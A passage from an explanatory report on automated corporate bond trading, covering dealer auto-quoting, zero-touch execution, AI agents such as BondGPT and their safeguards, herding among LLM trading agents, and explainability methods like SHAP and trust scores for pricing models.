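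In the simplest setting, the software displays the price and the trader types a bid. She can prevent the loss by bidding lower or not answering, but only if she knows about the downgrade. She might learn of it from a news feed or a colleague who follows the company. A screen like Katana's would not help, because the bank's position and the bond's price history look the same as they did an hour ago. If nothing else alerts her, she will type 98.25 and lose $45,000, even though she has full control of the decision.

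The desk could instead have the software fill in 98.25 and wait for her approval. She can still reject it, and the request expires if she does nothing. But she no longer has to come up with a price, so she has less reason to look closely at the bond. The desk can compensate by putting evidence that could count against the price next to the approval button, such as the company's current rating, today's headlines and the age of the last real quote.

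Suppose the software sends the bid unless the trader vetoes it within five seconds. The bid goes out if she is on the telephone. Even if she is watching, she can't read a rating report in five seconds, so she must already know about the downgrade when the request arrives. Four simultaneous requests would leave her little more than a second for each. A trader who distrusts the company's bonds would do better to remove them from the system than to wait for each countdown.

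Finally, the software might send the bid at once if the order is below $3 million and the bid is within 25 cents of the reference price. This order meets both conditions. This setting is level 7 on the scale if the system reports every trade to her and level 8 if she has to look them up. She can't stop the bid because the dealer already owns the bonds by the time she sees it. Only someone who acted earlier could have prevented the loss. A credit analyst who read about the downgrade could have suspended automatic quotes for the company. The people who wrote the rules could have connected a feed of rating changes, so that any downgrade suspended those quotes within seconds.

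With that feed, full automation would have avoided the loss more reliably than a busy trader with an approval button. But if the bad news were only a rumour among traders, no feed would carry it, and a trader who had heard it would be the better safeguard. The best setting therefore depends partly on where the information first appears.

The price limit fails here because it compares the bid with the same wrong estimate used to set it. Comparing the bid with a second vendor's price would be a better test, if that price is independent.

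A size limit caps the loss on each trade, though it doesn't make the price more accurate. If the limit were $500,000 and the client sold that amount, the dealer would lose $11,250. The client could then make the same trade three more times, so the dealer also needs a limit on its total purchases of the company's bonds.

*Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025) explains that the winning dealer learns the second-best quote, known as the cover price, just after the trade. If the cover is 95.90, the dealer has outbid its nearest rival by 2.35 points. It is too late to change the client's order, but a person or a program can use this information to stop quoting on the company's other bonds.

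### How dealers quote automatically

Many dealers use more than one of these settings at once. In 2017, a report by the consultancy Greenwich Associates, which Basar summarises, described how dealers were increasingly letting algorithms answer RFQs below a certain size or risk without any input from a trader. The algorithms adjusted the price for the client, the market's liquidity and the dealer's existing position.

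A limit on order size is different from a limit on risk. At a duration of 6, the client's order loses about $1,190 per basis point, while the same amount of a bond with a duration of 2 would lose about $400. A dealer that automated everything below $1,000 per basis point would send the client's order to a trader and quote automatically on the shorter bond. But this limit covers only yield movements that the dealer regards as normal, and even a short bond can lose many points in a day if its issuer gets into trouble.

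The rules also have to specify when a request goes to a person. A dealer might refer a request when the bond has no recent quotes, the confidence range is wide, or the market has moved sharply since the morning. The dealer can also track how often it wins. If it normally wins one request in ten and each result is independent, it has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of winning at least four out of five. Winning four of five requests to sell one company's bonds would be a good reason to stop and look for news. The dealer would already have made some bad purchases, but it could stop making more before it knew what had gone wrong.

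*Causal Interventions* describes the commercial pressure against cautious rules. Aggressive quotes win more requests, but they also expose the dealer to adverse selection, or trading with people who have better information. A desk that rewards only a high hit rate will tend to loosen its limits until it suffers adverse selection.

The same software now often both advises traders and trades on its own. Steve Tait of MarketAxess told The DESK that many major dealers have algorithms that suggest prices, trade autonomously and manage their own risk. One algorithm might automatically quote a price for $1 million of a bond but only suggest a price to a trader for $10 million. Each desk sets that threshold in its own rules and can change it overnight.

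### How investors execute without a trader

Investors automate their side of the RFQ. In zero-touch execution, also known as no-touch, a system sends and fills an order under preset rules without a trader handling it. MarketAxess's Auto-X, for example, sends the RFQ and accepts a reply for the client. When the gap between bid and ask widens, it adapts and returns questionable trades to a trader, according to Global Trading's *MarketAxess to Increase Automation with Adaptive Auto-X*. A similar tool from the trading platform MTS has live alerts, an audit trail and more than 20 settings that traders can change during the day.

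For the $2 million sale, the client might set the system to ask five dealers, require at least three bids, and accept the best one if it is no more than 10 cents below the CP+ bid of 98.28. Otherwise, the system returns the order to a trader. Suppose all five dealers know about the downgrade and the best bid is 95.95. That is 2.33 points below the CP+ bid, so the system returns the order. The trader looks for the reason, finds the downgrade, and decides whether to sell at the new price.

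An outdated reference price is less dangerous to this investor than to the dealer in the earlier example, because the investor compares it with bids from outsiders, who may have newer information. The dealer compared it with a bid calculated from the same estimate.

If one of the five dealers quotes automatically and still bids 98.25, the client's system accepts at once. Neither firm's trader has seen the order. The other bids, all near 96.00, are strong evidence of an error, but the client's rules use only the best bid. The client could add a rule that returns the order to a trader when the top two bids are far apart, but it has little commercial reason to do so, since the rule might cost it $45,000. The Greenwich report predicted in 2017 that automation by investors as well as dealers would lead to computers trading with each other in the bond market.

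Newer tools make more of the decisions. Adaptive Auto-X, which MarketAxess launched in 2023, can choose the size and timing of each trade, the trading method, and the possible counterparties. In The DESK's *Adaptive Auto-X creates choice in trade automation*, Gareth Coltman, the company's head of trading automation, says clients can constrain the tool as much as they like. The main settings are how much time it has and how urgent the order is. One version waits for other investors to take the opposite side. Another must finish by a deadline, so it looks for them first and can turn to an RFQ if necessary.

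The client could give Adaptive Auto-X the whole $2 million and a deadline of 4 p.m. The algorithm might sell $500,000 quietly in the morning and send an RFQ for the rest after lunch. If the downgrade came at noon, a check that ran only when the order began would miss it. The client's rules would need to recheck the conditions before each part of the sale.

### How much trading is automated

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026), reprinted in full by Treasury & Risk (2026), reports that algorithms account for roughly 54 percent of the volume of US investment-grade bonds that investors trade by RFQ on Tradeweb. The figure excludes telephone trades, other trading methods and other platforms. Barclays analysts found that electronic RFQs made up 40 percent of all trades in 2025, about 3 percentage points more than voice trades. If algorithms had the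 same share of RFQs on every platform, they would handle about a fifth of the market. That is only a rough guess, because it combines a share of volume with what may be a share of the number of trades.

Barclays also looked at block trades, which it defines as trades of $5 million or more. About 35 percent of investment-grade blocks now trade through RFQs and portfolio trades, in which an investor trades many bonds as one package. That share was 7 percent a little less than a decade ago. It measures electronic trading, not automated trading. Human traders still execute the other 65 percent of block volume.

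Morgan Stanley's algorithm can trade up to $12 million at a time, Treasury & Risk reports. The client's $2 million order is well within that limit. Investment-grade trades above $5 million make up 12 percent of the bank's algorithmic volume, up from a couple of percent five years ago. This figure covers only algorithmic trades, so it does not show how many of the bank's large trades people still handle.

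Barclays surveyed more than 100 institutional investor clients in the third quarter of 2024. The DESK's *Fixed Income Automation Surge* reports that 60 percent of those in the credit market used automated execution, up from 40 percent in earlier years. This is a share of firms, so one that automates only its smallest orders counts as much as one that automates nearly everything. Use has since continued to grow. Tradeweb told investors that more clients adopted AiEX, its automated execution service, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Markets Media (2026).

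Automated execution isn't always no-touch, since a trader may still start or check the order. In 2022, Auto-X handled 20 percent of trades on MarketAxess but only 8 percent of credit volume, so automated trades were much smaller than average. Of the automated trades, 36 percent were no-touch, or about 7 percent of all trades on the platform. The company later told Markets Media that about 40 percent of its automation was no-touch.

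The US bond trading desk at JP Morgan's wealth management business has gone much further. Daniel Blonshteyn, who runs it, told a 2026 conference that the desk is 80 percent automated, meaning zero-touch execution under rules his team sets beforehand (Barnes, 2026, *FILS US 2026*). He did not specify whether that is 80 percent of trades or of their value. He thinks the right level is in the 80s, perhaps the mid-80s. He said that trading has quadrupled while the staff has halved, and that someone is still responsible for every trade without having to handle it. He added that the desk could not work this way unless it trusted the accuracy of its prices.

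Suppose these figures refer to the number of trades, and that ten people once handled 100 a day by hand, or ten each. Five people would now be responsible for 400 a day. They would handle 80 by hand, or 16 each, and each would also be responsible for 64 automated trades. Each trader would have more manual work than before, probably on the harder trades, and would have to fit any supervision of the automated trades around it.

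## AI agents that prepare and launch bond trades

The automatic execution tools described so far follow rules that a trader enters as settings. Since June 2026, traders on one US platform have also been able to describe a trade in a sentence and have an AI agent work out what to do. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out several steps towards a goal.

A pricing engine such as CP+ takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a few numbers. Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can take a request in ordinary words. By itself, it only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a bond database, a price feed or an order form. The model writes a command that names a tool and its inputs, and other software runs the command and returns the result as text. The model then uses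 that result to write either the next command or its final answer.

Suppose the client's trader types, "Find out what my bond is worth and prepare a sale of all $2 million." An agent might look up the bond, search for comparable bonds, fetch today's yields, calculate a price, and fill in a trade ticket (an electronic order form) with the names of five dealers. A pricing engine would only calculate the price. The agent chooses its steps instead of following a sequence written in advance, so it can handle requests that its developers didn't foresee. It can also make mistakes in choices that a pricing engine doesn't make, for instance by picking a different bond from the same company.

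### Why the same request can give different results

Once its training is finished, a model made of decision trees gives the same price whenever it gets the same inputs. A language model usually doesn't repeat itself so exactly. It calculates a score for each possible next word, turns the scores into probabilities, and in most products picks a word at random according to those probabilities:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

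Here zᵢ is the score of word i, the sum runs over all possible words, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the agent must decide whether comparable bonds should mature within one year of the client's bond or within two, and the scores for "one" and "two" are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it chooses "one" 73 percent of the time. This rises to 88 percent at 0.5 and almost 100 percent close to zero.

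The choice of group can change the price. If yields have risen by 10 basis points in the narrower group and by 14 in the wider one, the duration formula gives a price of 98.41 or 98.17, a difference of about $4,750 on the order. An experienced trader could justify using either group.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but results can still vary. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can change the last digits of a word's score. When two words have nearly equal scores, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. The provider may also switch to a newer version of the model.

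All this makes testing harder, because one correct run doesn't show how often the agent will get a request right. If an agent picks the wrong bond in 1 percent of runs, 100 test runs still have a 37 percent chance of all being correct. A tester needs 299 runs without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, and that result covers only one request in one state of the market. Errors also accumulate across steps. If each of five steps independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, all five succeed only 95 percent of the time.

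Developers can limit the problem by letting the language model interpret the request and leaving the arithmetic and the order limits to ordinary code. Testers can then compare the bond, direction, size and price on each ticket and ignore harmless differences in wording.

### BondGPT, from answers to trades

The most developed public example in corporate bonds is BondGPT, from LTX, a trading platform owned by the financial technology company Broadridge. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘bond kings’ Bill Gross and Jeffrey Gundlach made billions*, covered its launch in June 2023. According to A-Team Insight's *LTX Brings Agentic Capabilities to BondGPT, Moving From Answers to Execution*, BondGPT at launch answered questions about the bond market, and traders had to place any resulting trade elsewhere.

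LTX then added a feature that let users generate a list of trades with GPT technology and execute it by RFQ, according to FF News' *LTX, A Broadridge Company, Releases GenAI-Powered List Trading Functionality*. In June 2025, LTX introduced BondGPT Intelligence, which anticipates users' questions based on the stage of the trade they have reached, as FF News' *LTX, a Broadridge Company, Expands Generative AI Capabilities With BondGPT Intelligence* (2025) reports.

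On 16 June 2026, LTX (2026) announced agents that users create with simple instructions. When the market meets conditions the user has described, an agent can send an alert, create a trade ticket, select dealers, launch an RFQ, or accept a price. Unlike the list feature, which responds to a trader asking for trades at the screen, an agent may act hours after its user wrote the instruction, when the user is busy with something else. On the ten-level scale, an agent that fills in a ticket and waits for approval is at level 5, while one that accepts the price itself is at level 7 or above.

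LTX's chief executive, Jim Kwiatkowski, told A-Team Insight that automatic execution was live from the start. He said clients were mainly using agents for monitoring and alerts, and he expected clients to require human approval at first and delegate more as their trust grew. The same article reports that Broadridge does not build end-to-end autonomous processes. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that can spot an offer, ask dealers for prices and accept a price without approval.

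LTX doesn't specify whether the language model translates an instruction into fixed conditions once or interprets it again each time the market moves. Kwiatkowski's statement that the trader predefines every action, including its parameters and conditions, suggests that the model translates it once. In that case, the trader can check the translation before switching the agent on, and the agent will then behave much like older rule-based tools. If the model reinterprets the instruction each time, a correct result one day is weaker evidence that the agent will act correctly the next.

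### What each safeguard can stop

LTX lists four safeguards: human approval, limits on the size and scope of trades, an explanation before each action, and a full audit record. The company's announcement describes these safeguards but includes no test results. Suppose the client tells an agent to ask five dealers for bids on the $2 million of bonds and to accept the best one if it is no more than 10 cents below the reference bid of 98.28.

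Human approval can stop any mistake that the trader notices in time, including one that nobody wrote a rule for. Its value depends on which step needs approval. If the trader approves only the final price, the agent has already told five dealers that someone wants to sell $2 million of this bond, and rejecting their bids doesn't take that information back. Approval also can't catch trades the agent should have proposed but didn't. Clients can skip approval entirely, since automatic execution is available.

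A limit on size would catch an agent that turned a $2 million trade into a $20 million one, but not an agent that sold the wrong bond in the right amount. To catch that, the client needs a limit on scope that specifies the individual bond, not just the company. As with a dealer's automatic quotes, the client also needs a limit on the total, in case the agent fails to register its first sale and sells again. Unlike approval, these limits work when nobody is watching. The law requires some trading limits whether or not a language model is involved.

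If an AI agent explains its reasoning before it acts, a trader can catch a bad assumption. For example, if the explanation shows that the agent compared the client's bond with bonds from a different industry, the trader can stop the agent. This works only if someone reads the explanation before the trade, which automatic execution does not require.

An audit record can help prevent future bad trades, though it can't stop the trade it describes. A useful record for an agent contains the instruction, the model version, the data the agent retrieved and every command it issued. Investigators can't rely on running the request again, because the agent may act differently the second time.

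The automatic limits can allow a trade at a stale price. Suppose a stronger company has just agreed to buy the issuer, and the client's bonds are now worth 99.50. The reference bid is still 98.28, and all five dealers' systems are quoting from similarly old estimates. The agent accepts the best bid, 98.25, and the client loses $25,000. When A-Team Insight asked Kwiatkowski about agents that act on stale or mispriced conditions, he answered that the safeguards are there to make sure an agent "can only act within a clearly defined envelope", but this sale is within that envelope.

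### One standing instruction

A standing instruction stays in force until its conditions occur or the user cancels it. *AI悄然入场*, an October 2026 article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives several examples of how credit investors use BondGPT's agents. In one, the instruction is to prepare a ticket when a 10-year industrial bond rated BBB or better is offered at a spread of 85 basis points or more, with an offer size of at least $5 million.

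This time the user is a buyer, and their one-sentence instruction specifies much of the trade. It still leaves choices to the agent, or to the software that translates the instruction.

| Words in the instruction | What the user decided | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year | Roughly how long to lend | Whether a bond with 9.6 years left counts |
| Industrial | The sector | Which classification of companies to use |
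| Rated BBB or better | The lowest acceptable rating | Whose rating counts if two agencies disagree |
| Offered | Someone must be willing to sell | Whether an indication that isn't binding is enough |
| Spread of 85 basis points or more | The lowest acceptable reward for credit risk | Which Treasury yield to subtract, and from what moment |
| Prepare a ticket | The agent stops before trading | The amount, the dealers and the price limit |

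Small choices, such as which Treasury yield to compare a bond with, can decide whether an agent prepares a trade. Suppose a bond with 9.6 years left yields 5.32 percent and the ten-year Treasury yields 4.48 percent. The spread is 84 basis points, which is too small for the agent to act. If the agent instead estimates a Treasury yield for exactly 9.6 years and gets 4.46 percent, the spread is 86 basis points and the agent prepares a ticket.

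The part that the user did decide has a more serious weakness. A spread can exceed 85 basis points because a bond has become cheap, or because the company has become riskier. Suppose a company's bonds normally trade at a spread of 70 basis points, and a rumour that it will borrow heavily for a takeover pushes the spread to 95. The rating agencies haven't reacted yet, so the bonds meet every condition. If the user buys $5 million and the spread widens by another 30 basis points, a duration of 8 makes the loss about $120,000. With a ticket, a trader at least has the chance to ask why the bond suddenly qualifies, whereas if the instruction ended with "buy it", the agent could buy without anyone asking.

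The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that agents shift the critical decision from the trade to the design of the system's limits and thresholds. This describes the choice of 85 basis points better than the choices in the right-hand column of the table, because the user may not know that those exist and the model may make them differently next time. A desk can return those choices to the user by having the agent restate the instruction with every term defined before it starts.

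Some of the other instructions 张 lists need less interpretation. One is to send an alert when the spread on a bond rated CCC, near the bottom of the rating scale, widens by more than 50 basis points from the previous day's close. If that alert is wrong, a trader loses a minute or two.

### How desks use agents now

Most desks that use agents still don't let them make the final decision. 张 reports that early adopters mostly use them to gather information, analyse data, interpret complicated bond terms and summarise news. Traders usually don't trust AI to execute on its own, and some firms' compliance rules ban agents altogether. The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026) reports that at Aberdeen Investments, agents with access to the company's data, processes and policies handle heavy tasks for the trading team.

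Barclays surveyed 410 institutional investors across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to Hedgeweek's *AI boosting credit investment workflows rather than replacing traders, finds Barclays survey*. Research was the most common use of AI, and most respondents gave AI only a minor role in trading. Nearly three-quarters of the hedge funds used AI every day. The survey, published in June 2026, covers AI in general, so it can't show how many firms use agents, and it came too early to capture much use of BondGPT's agents.

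Practitioners disagree about how long this caution will last. In October 2026 Michael Roberts, who runs corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, said that banks might let agents trade in place of people within two years, though he wanted humans to stay in the loop (Al Bayan, *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتداولون في السندات قريباً*, 2026). John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson told 张 that his firm sees AI as a way to strengthen human decisions. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. A week later, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production.

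Traders have an obvious interest in predicting that firms will still need them, and some of their managers take a different view. *AI could shrink trader roles*, an article in Risk.net, quotes one manager who wonders whether to replace ten traders with "eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager". The buy-side traders whom Barnes heard at a Boston conference in 2026 gave a reason for caution that has less to do with their own jobs, arguing that a firm's duties to its clients must limit how far it scales up AI.

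### Whether agents would all sell at once

Barclays has also warned that as more agents respond to the same data and signals, they may act together and cause bursts of volatility, though it calls this risk theoretical. In the example 张 reports, several models detect that a company's credit is worsening, all cut their holdings, and amplify the fall in price. If 20 funds' agents each asked for bids on $2 million of the client's bond within a minute, dealers would be asked to buy $40 million of it, and each purchase would lower the next bid.

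Nobody has yet observed this in the bond market. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory market in which Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, made language models trade with one another. They chose fourteen models, all of which their paper calls frontier models, though they date from 2024 and 2025. In most sessions, 20 copies of one model traded a single share for 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. Each copy began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 percent interest per round, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. The average dividend was therefore 0.7, which made a share worth:

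0.7 / 0.05 = 14

The value of the shares stayed the same because the experimenters bought back every share at a fixed price at the end. In each round, the agents wrote down their plans, forecast prices and submitted orders. An auction then set the price at which the most shares would be traded.

An agent that did the division would have had no reason to pay much more than 14. On average, prices still rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. The agents forecast that recent price rises would continue. A 10 percent return in the latest period was associated with a forecast about 1.2 percentage points higher for the current period and 6.1 points higher over ten periods. All the models were also more willing to sell shares that had gained than shares that had lost, as human investors often are.

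The size of the bubbles varied greatly between models. Ouyang and Sui measured the average squared distance between the share's price and its correct value of 14. It was 0.001 for DeepSeek V3, whose market hardly left the correct price, and 113.8 for Llama 3.1 70B, a typical error of more than 10 units. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model from the same family, scored 0.05. A trading desk may therefore need to retest an agent after its underlying model is updated.

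These results support one part of Barclays' concern, since models from different companies shared the same biases. Buying agents from several vendors may provide less variety than it seems. Mixing models didn't reliably help either. When Ouyang and Sui put 12 copies of one model in a market with 12 of another, the mispricing was sometimes between the two models' separate results and sometimes as bad as the worse one's. Prompts written to suppress the biases shrank the bubbles, and prompts written to strengthen them made the bubbles bigger. Desks could use such prompts to make their agents steadier, but a popular prompt template could also push many firms' agents the same way.

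The laboratory differed greatly from a bond desk. It had one central auction, no dealers and no RFQs, and no person approved any order. Its share had a known value, whereas nobody knows exactly what the client's bond is worth. A corporate bond also has less room for a bubble, because its payments are fixed and a buyer who pays far too much can calculate the loss in advance. Most importantly, no news arrived, so the experiment didn't test the situation in Barclays' example. A closer test would show the same downgrade to agents from many firms, let them send RFQs to dealers with limited capacity to buy more bonds, and count how many agents tried to sell in the first minute.

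## What an explanation must do for a trader, a validator and a supervisor

Several people may need an explanation of the same price, and they have different amounts of time. A trader has a few seconds to decide whether to trust the estimate of 98.40. A model validator, who tests a bank's models independently of the people who built them, has weeks to find out where the estimates go wrong. Months after the trade, a supervisor or the client may ask why the dealer paid 98.25.

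*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single result, from global ones, which cover how the whole model works. According to the review, end users mostly want local explanations, while developers and regulators want global ones and far more detail. It cites a study in which supervisors considered every type of information about a model relevant, while banks considered only some of it relevant.

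### What a trader can use in a few seconds

When the estimate falls from 99.00 to 98.40, the trader first wants to know why. With the hand calculation, the trader can work out the answer from the formula. A rise of 6 basis points in Treasury yields lowered the estimate by about 36 cents, and a rise of 4 basis points in credit spreads lowered it by about 24 cents. A model made of hundreds of trees has no such breakdown, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

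The best-known way to produce one is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Each input gets the average change in the estimate that results from adding it to the inputs the model already knows:

contribution of input j = Σ [ |S|! (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

P is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's estimate from those inputs alone. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The contributions always add up to the difference between the estimate and a baseline. The baseline is normally the average of the values that the model is trained to predict. To explain a change since the last trade,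 a developer can instead use the inputs from three days ago, when the model's estimate was 99.00.

Suppose the model's three inputs are Treasury yields, credit spreads on comparable bonds, and dealers' recent bids for the client's bond. Updating Treasury yields lowers the estimate by 36 cents, whatever the other inputs are. Updating only the spreads lowers it by 10 cents, and updating only the bids lowers it by 6. Updating spreads and bids together lowers it by 24 cents instead of 16, because the model gives wider spreads more weight when dealers have also cut their bids. How much of the 24 cents is attributed to each input therefore depends on which is updated first, and SHAP averages over the possible orders.

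| Input | Spreads before bids | Bids before spreads | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury yields | −36 cents | −36 cents | −36 cents |
| Credit spreads | −10 cents | −18 cents | −14 cents |
| Dealers' bids | −14 cents | −6 cents | −10 cents |
| Total | −60 cents | −60 cents | −60 cents |

If a trader knows that the recent bids all came from one dealer who always bids low, she can disregard 10 cents of the fall, which is $2,000 on the order.

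The split describes the model's arithmetic, though, and the market may work differently. The split assigns 14 cents to credit spreads, but the bond would not necessarily be worth 14 cents more if spreads had not moved. Worry about a recession, for which the model has no input, may have both widened spreads and lowered bids.

An input that the model lacks gets no contribution. In the earlier downgrade example, the bond is really worth 96.00, but the table would still add up to 60 cents, with no sign of the other $2.40. The contributions add up whether the estimate is right or wrong, so the trader can't use them to decide whether to believe it.

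Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, tried to fill that gap. Their method explains an estimate by identifying the past trades that most influenced it. They worked at the asset manager BlackRock and tested the method on US corporate bonds.

Their model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of past trades. In each tree, the client's order ends up in a final group with some of those trades, and the tree predicts the average of their price changes. The forest's estimate is therefore a weighted average of past price changes:

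estimated change = k₁y₁ + k₂y₂ + … + k_N y_N

Here y is the price change in a past trade and k is its weight, which the paper calls its proximity to the new order. A trade has a high weight if it shares a final group with the order in many trees, especially if those groups are small. Suppose only three trades have any weight for the client's bond (the figures are invented).

| Past trade | Weight | Price change | Model's error on that trade |
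|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −50 cents | 10 cents |
| B | 0.3 | −60 cents | 20 cents |
| C | 0.2 | −85 cents | 45 cents |

The weighted average of the price changes is −60 cents, which gives the estimate of 98.40. The same weights applied to the errors give a trust score of 20 cents, and a higher score means less trust. If the model's average error on its training trades is 10 cents, the model has been twice as inaccurate as usual on trades like this one. The trader might also recognise trade C as a sale by a fund in trouble. Without that trade, the estimate would be about 6 cents higher.

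Rosaler and colleagues trained their forest on TRACE trades from August 2022 to April 2023 and tested it on the next three months. They used a random sample of 10,000 trades to save computing time. One of the forest's 18 inputs was a rough estimate made from recent trades and quotes. The forest's typical error was about 9 percent smaller than that of the rough estimate.

In the test, the average error rose steadily with the trust score. One poor estimate had a score of 36.67, about twice the training average of 18.27, while one good estimate had a score of 7.23. A second model predicted only whether the price would rise or fall, and was right 81 percent of the time. For one of its wrong predictions, past trades carrying 62 percent of the weight had moved in the predicted direction, compared with 98 percent for one of its correct predictions.

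These results come from one three-month period. No traders took part, so the results don't show that seeing past trades improves anyone's decisions. The explanation is also longer than the example suggests, because about 500 trades, a fifteenth of the training set, contributed to a typical estimate. A screen could show the five that contributed most, but they might account for little of the price. The score, like other confidence measures, would not reflect the downgrade.

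The approach also works beyond random forests. Rosaler and colleagues point to a method for calculating similar weights for gradient boosting, the technique behind CP+. Commercial tools now provide a measure with the same purpose, though the mathematics may differ. SOLVE calculates a confidence score with each price and takes the size of the trade into account. In the company's back-test on 7.3 million trades, prices with higher scores had smaller errors. For a trader with four requests on the screen, a single confidence score is probably more useful than a list of contributions.

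### What a validator needs to find out

A validator examines thousands of estimates to learn what the model relies on and when it fails. Validators commonly rank the inputs by the average size of their SHAP contributions. An irrelevant input near the top of the ranking would indicate a problem.

This ranking is unreliable when inputs move together, as they usually do in bond markets. SHAP has to replace the inputs it leaves out. Common versions draw the replacement values from the data without regard to the inputs they keep, so the model may have to price a bond with a CCC rating and the spread of an AAA one. The training data contains no such bond, but the resulting price still affects the average.

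Cickovic and Serafino (2026), who review models at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, measured the problem in *Explainability in machine learning*. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, and calculated the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The inputs were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20. They trained four kinds of model, applied SHAP and three other explanation methods, and compared how each method ranked the inputs with the true weights. They repeated this 500 times.

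All the methods recovered the true ranking almost perfectly when the inputs were independent, with scores near 1. When the inputs were correlated, median scores were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some were negative. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs that hardly mattered rose to the top.

The test compares each explanation with the formula that generated the data, so the models may be partly responsible for the low scores. If a model has learned to use one input as a stand-in for another, an explanation can describe the model faithfully and still score badly. Whether the error comes from the model or the explanation, the validator would draw the wrong conclusion about what drives the price.

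The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, warned before the result was published that these techniques were "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter. The warning appeared in *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with firms. It relies on the same experiment, so it isn't separate evidence.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting contributions for groups of related inputs. In the running example, the validator could combine Treasury yields and credit spreads into a market-wide contribution of −50 cents and leave −10 cents for news about the bond itself. The group's total doesn't depend on how SHAP divides the 50 cents between yields and spreads, which tend to move together.

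They also suggest testing how the model responds to changes in its inputs. A validator could raise the spread on comparable bonds by 10, 100 and 300 basis points and compare the model's estimates with those from the duration formula. If the model's estimate stops falling beyond 100 basis points, the training data probably contained no larger rise. Changing one input while holding the rest fixed can create the same impossible bonds as SHAP, so it is better to replay a real episode, such as March 2020, with all the inputs moving as they did then.

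The most direct test compares past estimates with later trades. The validator should separate the errors by rating, order size and days since the last trade. Trust scores also help, because they can show where the model has been inaccurate or has few past trades to learn from.

### Readable models or well-tested ones

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argues that an explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model, which must sometimes disagree with the first, because if it always agreed, one could use it instead. She also argues that readable models can often be about as accurate as black boxes on data in tables with meaningful columns, which is the kind of data a bond pricing model uses.

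Yeo and colleagues take the more common view that readable models frequently perform too poorly because they miss complex relationships, though they add that black boxes don't always do better. In bonds, Zhou (2024), in *Explainable AI in Request-for-Quote*, compares the two directly. Her models predict whether a client will accept a dealer's quote. The simplest is logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight:

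chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_P x_P)))

If the weight on the bid is 0.2 for each cent of price, each extra cent multiplies the odds of winning by 1.22. A dealer with a 20 percent chance of winning would raise it to about 23 percent by bidding one cent more. A trader can check whether that is plausible without any other tool.

Zhou's results show little sign of the trade-off she describes between accuracy and readability. Logistic regression was right on 90.0 percent of the test quotes, ahead of two black-box methods, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) at 89.1 percent and a random forest at 87.9 percent. A hybrid of a decision tree and a neural network, which she presents as a readable compromise, reached 90.6 percent. On 3,000 test quotes, logistic regression got 27 more right than XGBoost.

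This would support Rudin if the quotes were real, but dealers keep their RFQ records private, so Zhou simulated about 10,000 quotes. They were also for forward contracts on mortgage-backed securities, not corporate bonds. The simulation is hard to follow, because Zhou's formula for whether a client accepts omits the quoted price and would have clients accept nearly every quote, while her accuracy figures imply that they accepted about half. The study shows how a dealer could build a readable model of an RFQ, but not how accurate one would be on a real desk.

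The opposing view is that a bank can rely on a model it can't interpret if it tests and monitors the model well enough. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) allows for this, noting that a bank may find it more practical to compare some models with others, or to use measures of interpretability, than to evaluate their theory.

Bond pricing suits this approach better than many uses of AI, because a dealer learns within days how thousands of estimates compared with actual trades. But an estimate can't be tested if the bond doesn't trade, and last year's trades are little help in judging how a model would perform in a crisis unlike any in the data. A readable model has an advantage in those cases, because the validator can see in advance what it would do. A readable model with no input for rating changes would also miss the downgrade, but the omission would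 be easier to spot.

A dealer could use both models, quoting from the more accurate one, running the duration formula alongside it, and sending the order to a trader when the two differ by more than 50 cents. In its slides, the PRA similarly proposes that firms approve fallback models in advance in case an AI model deteriorates too quickly to repair. It adds that simpler techniques may be better where AI improves performance only a little.

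### What a supervisor or client asks afterwards

The dealer's price of 98.25 came from the model's estimate and a quoting formula. The model took the price from 99.00 to 98.40, and the SHAP table divides those 60 cents among the model's inputs. The formula then took off another 15 cents for the dealer's margin, inventory and hit ratio. Anyone with the formula and its settings can repeat that second step exactly, so it needs no SHAP.

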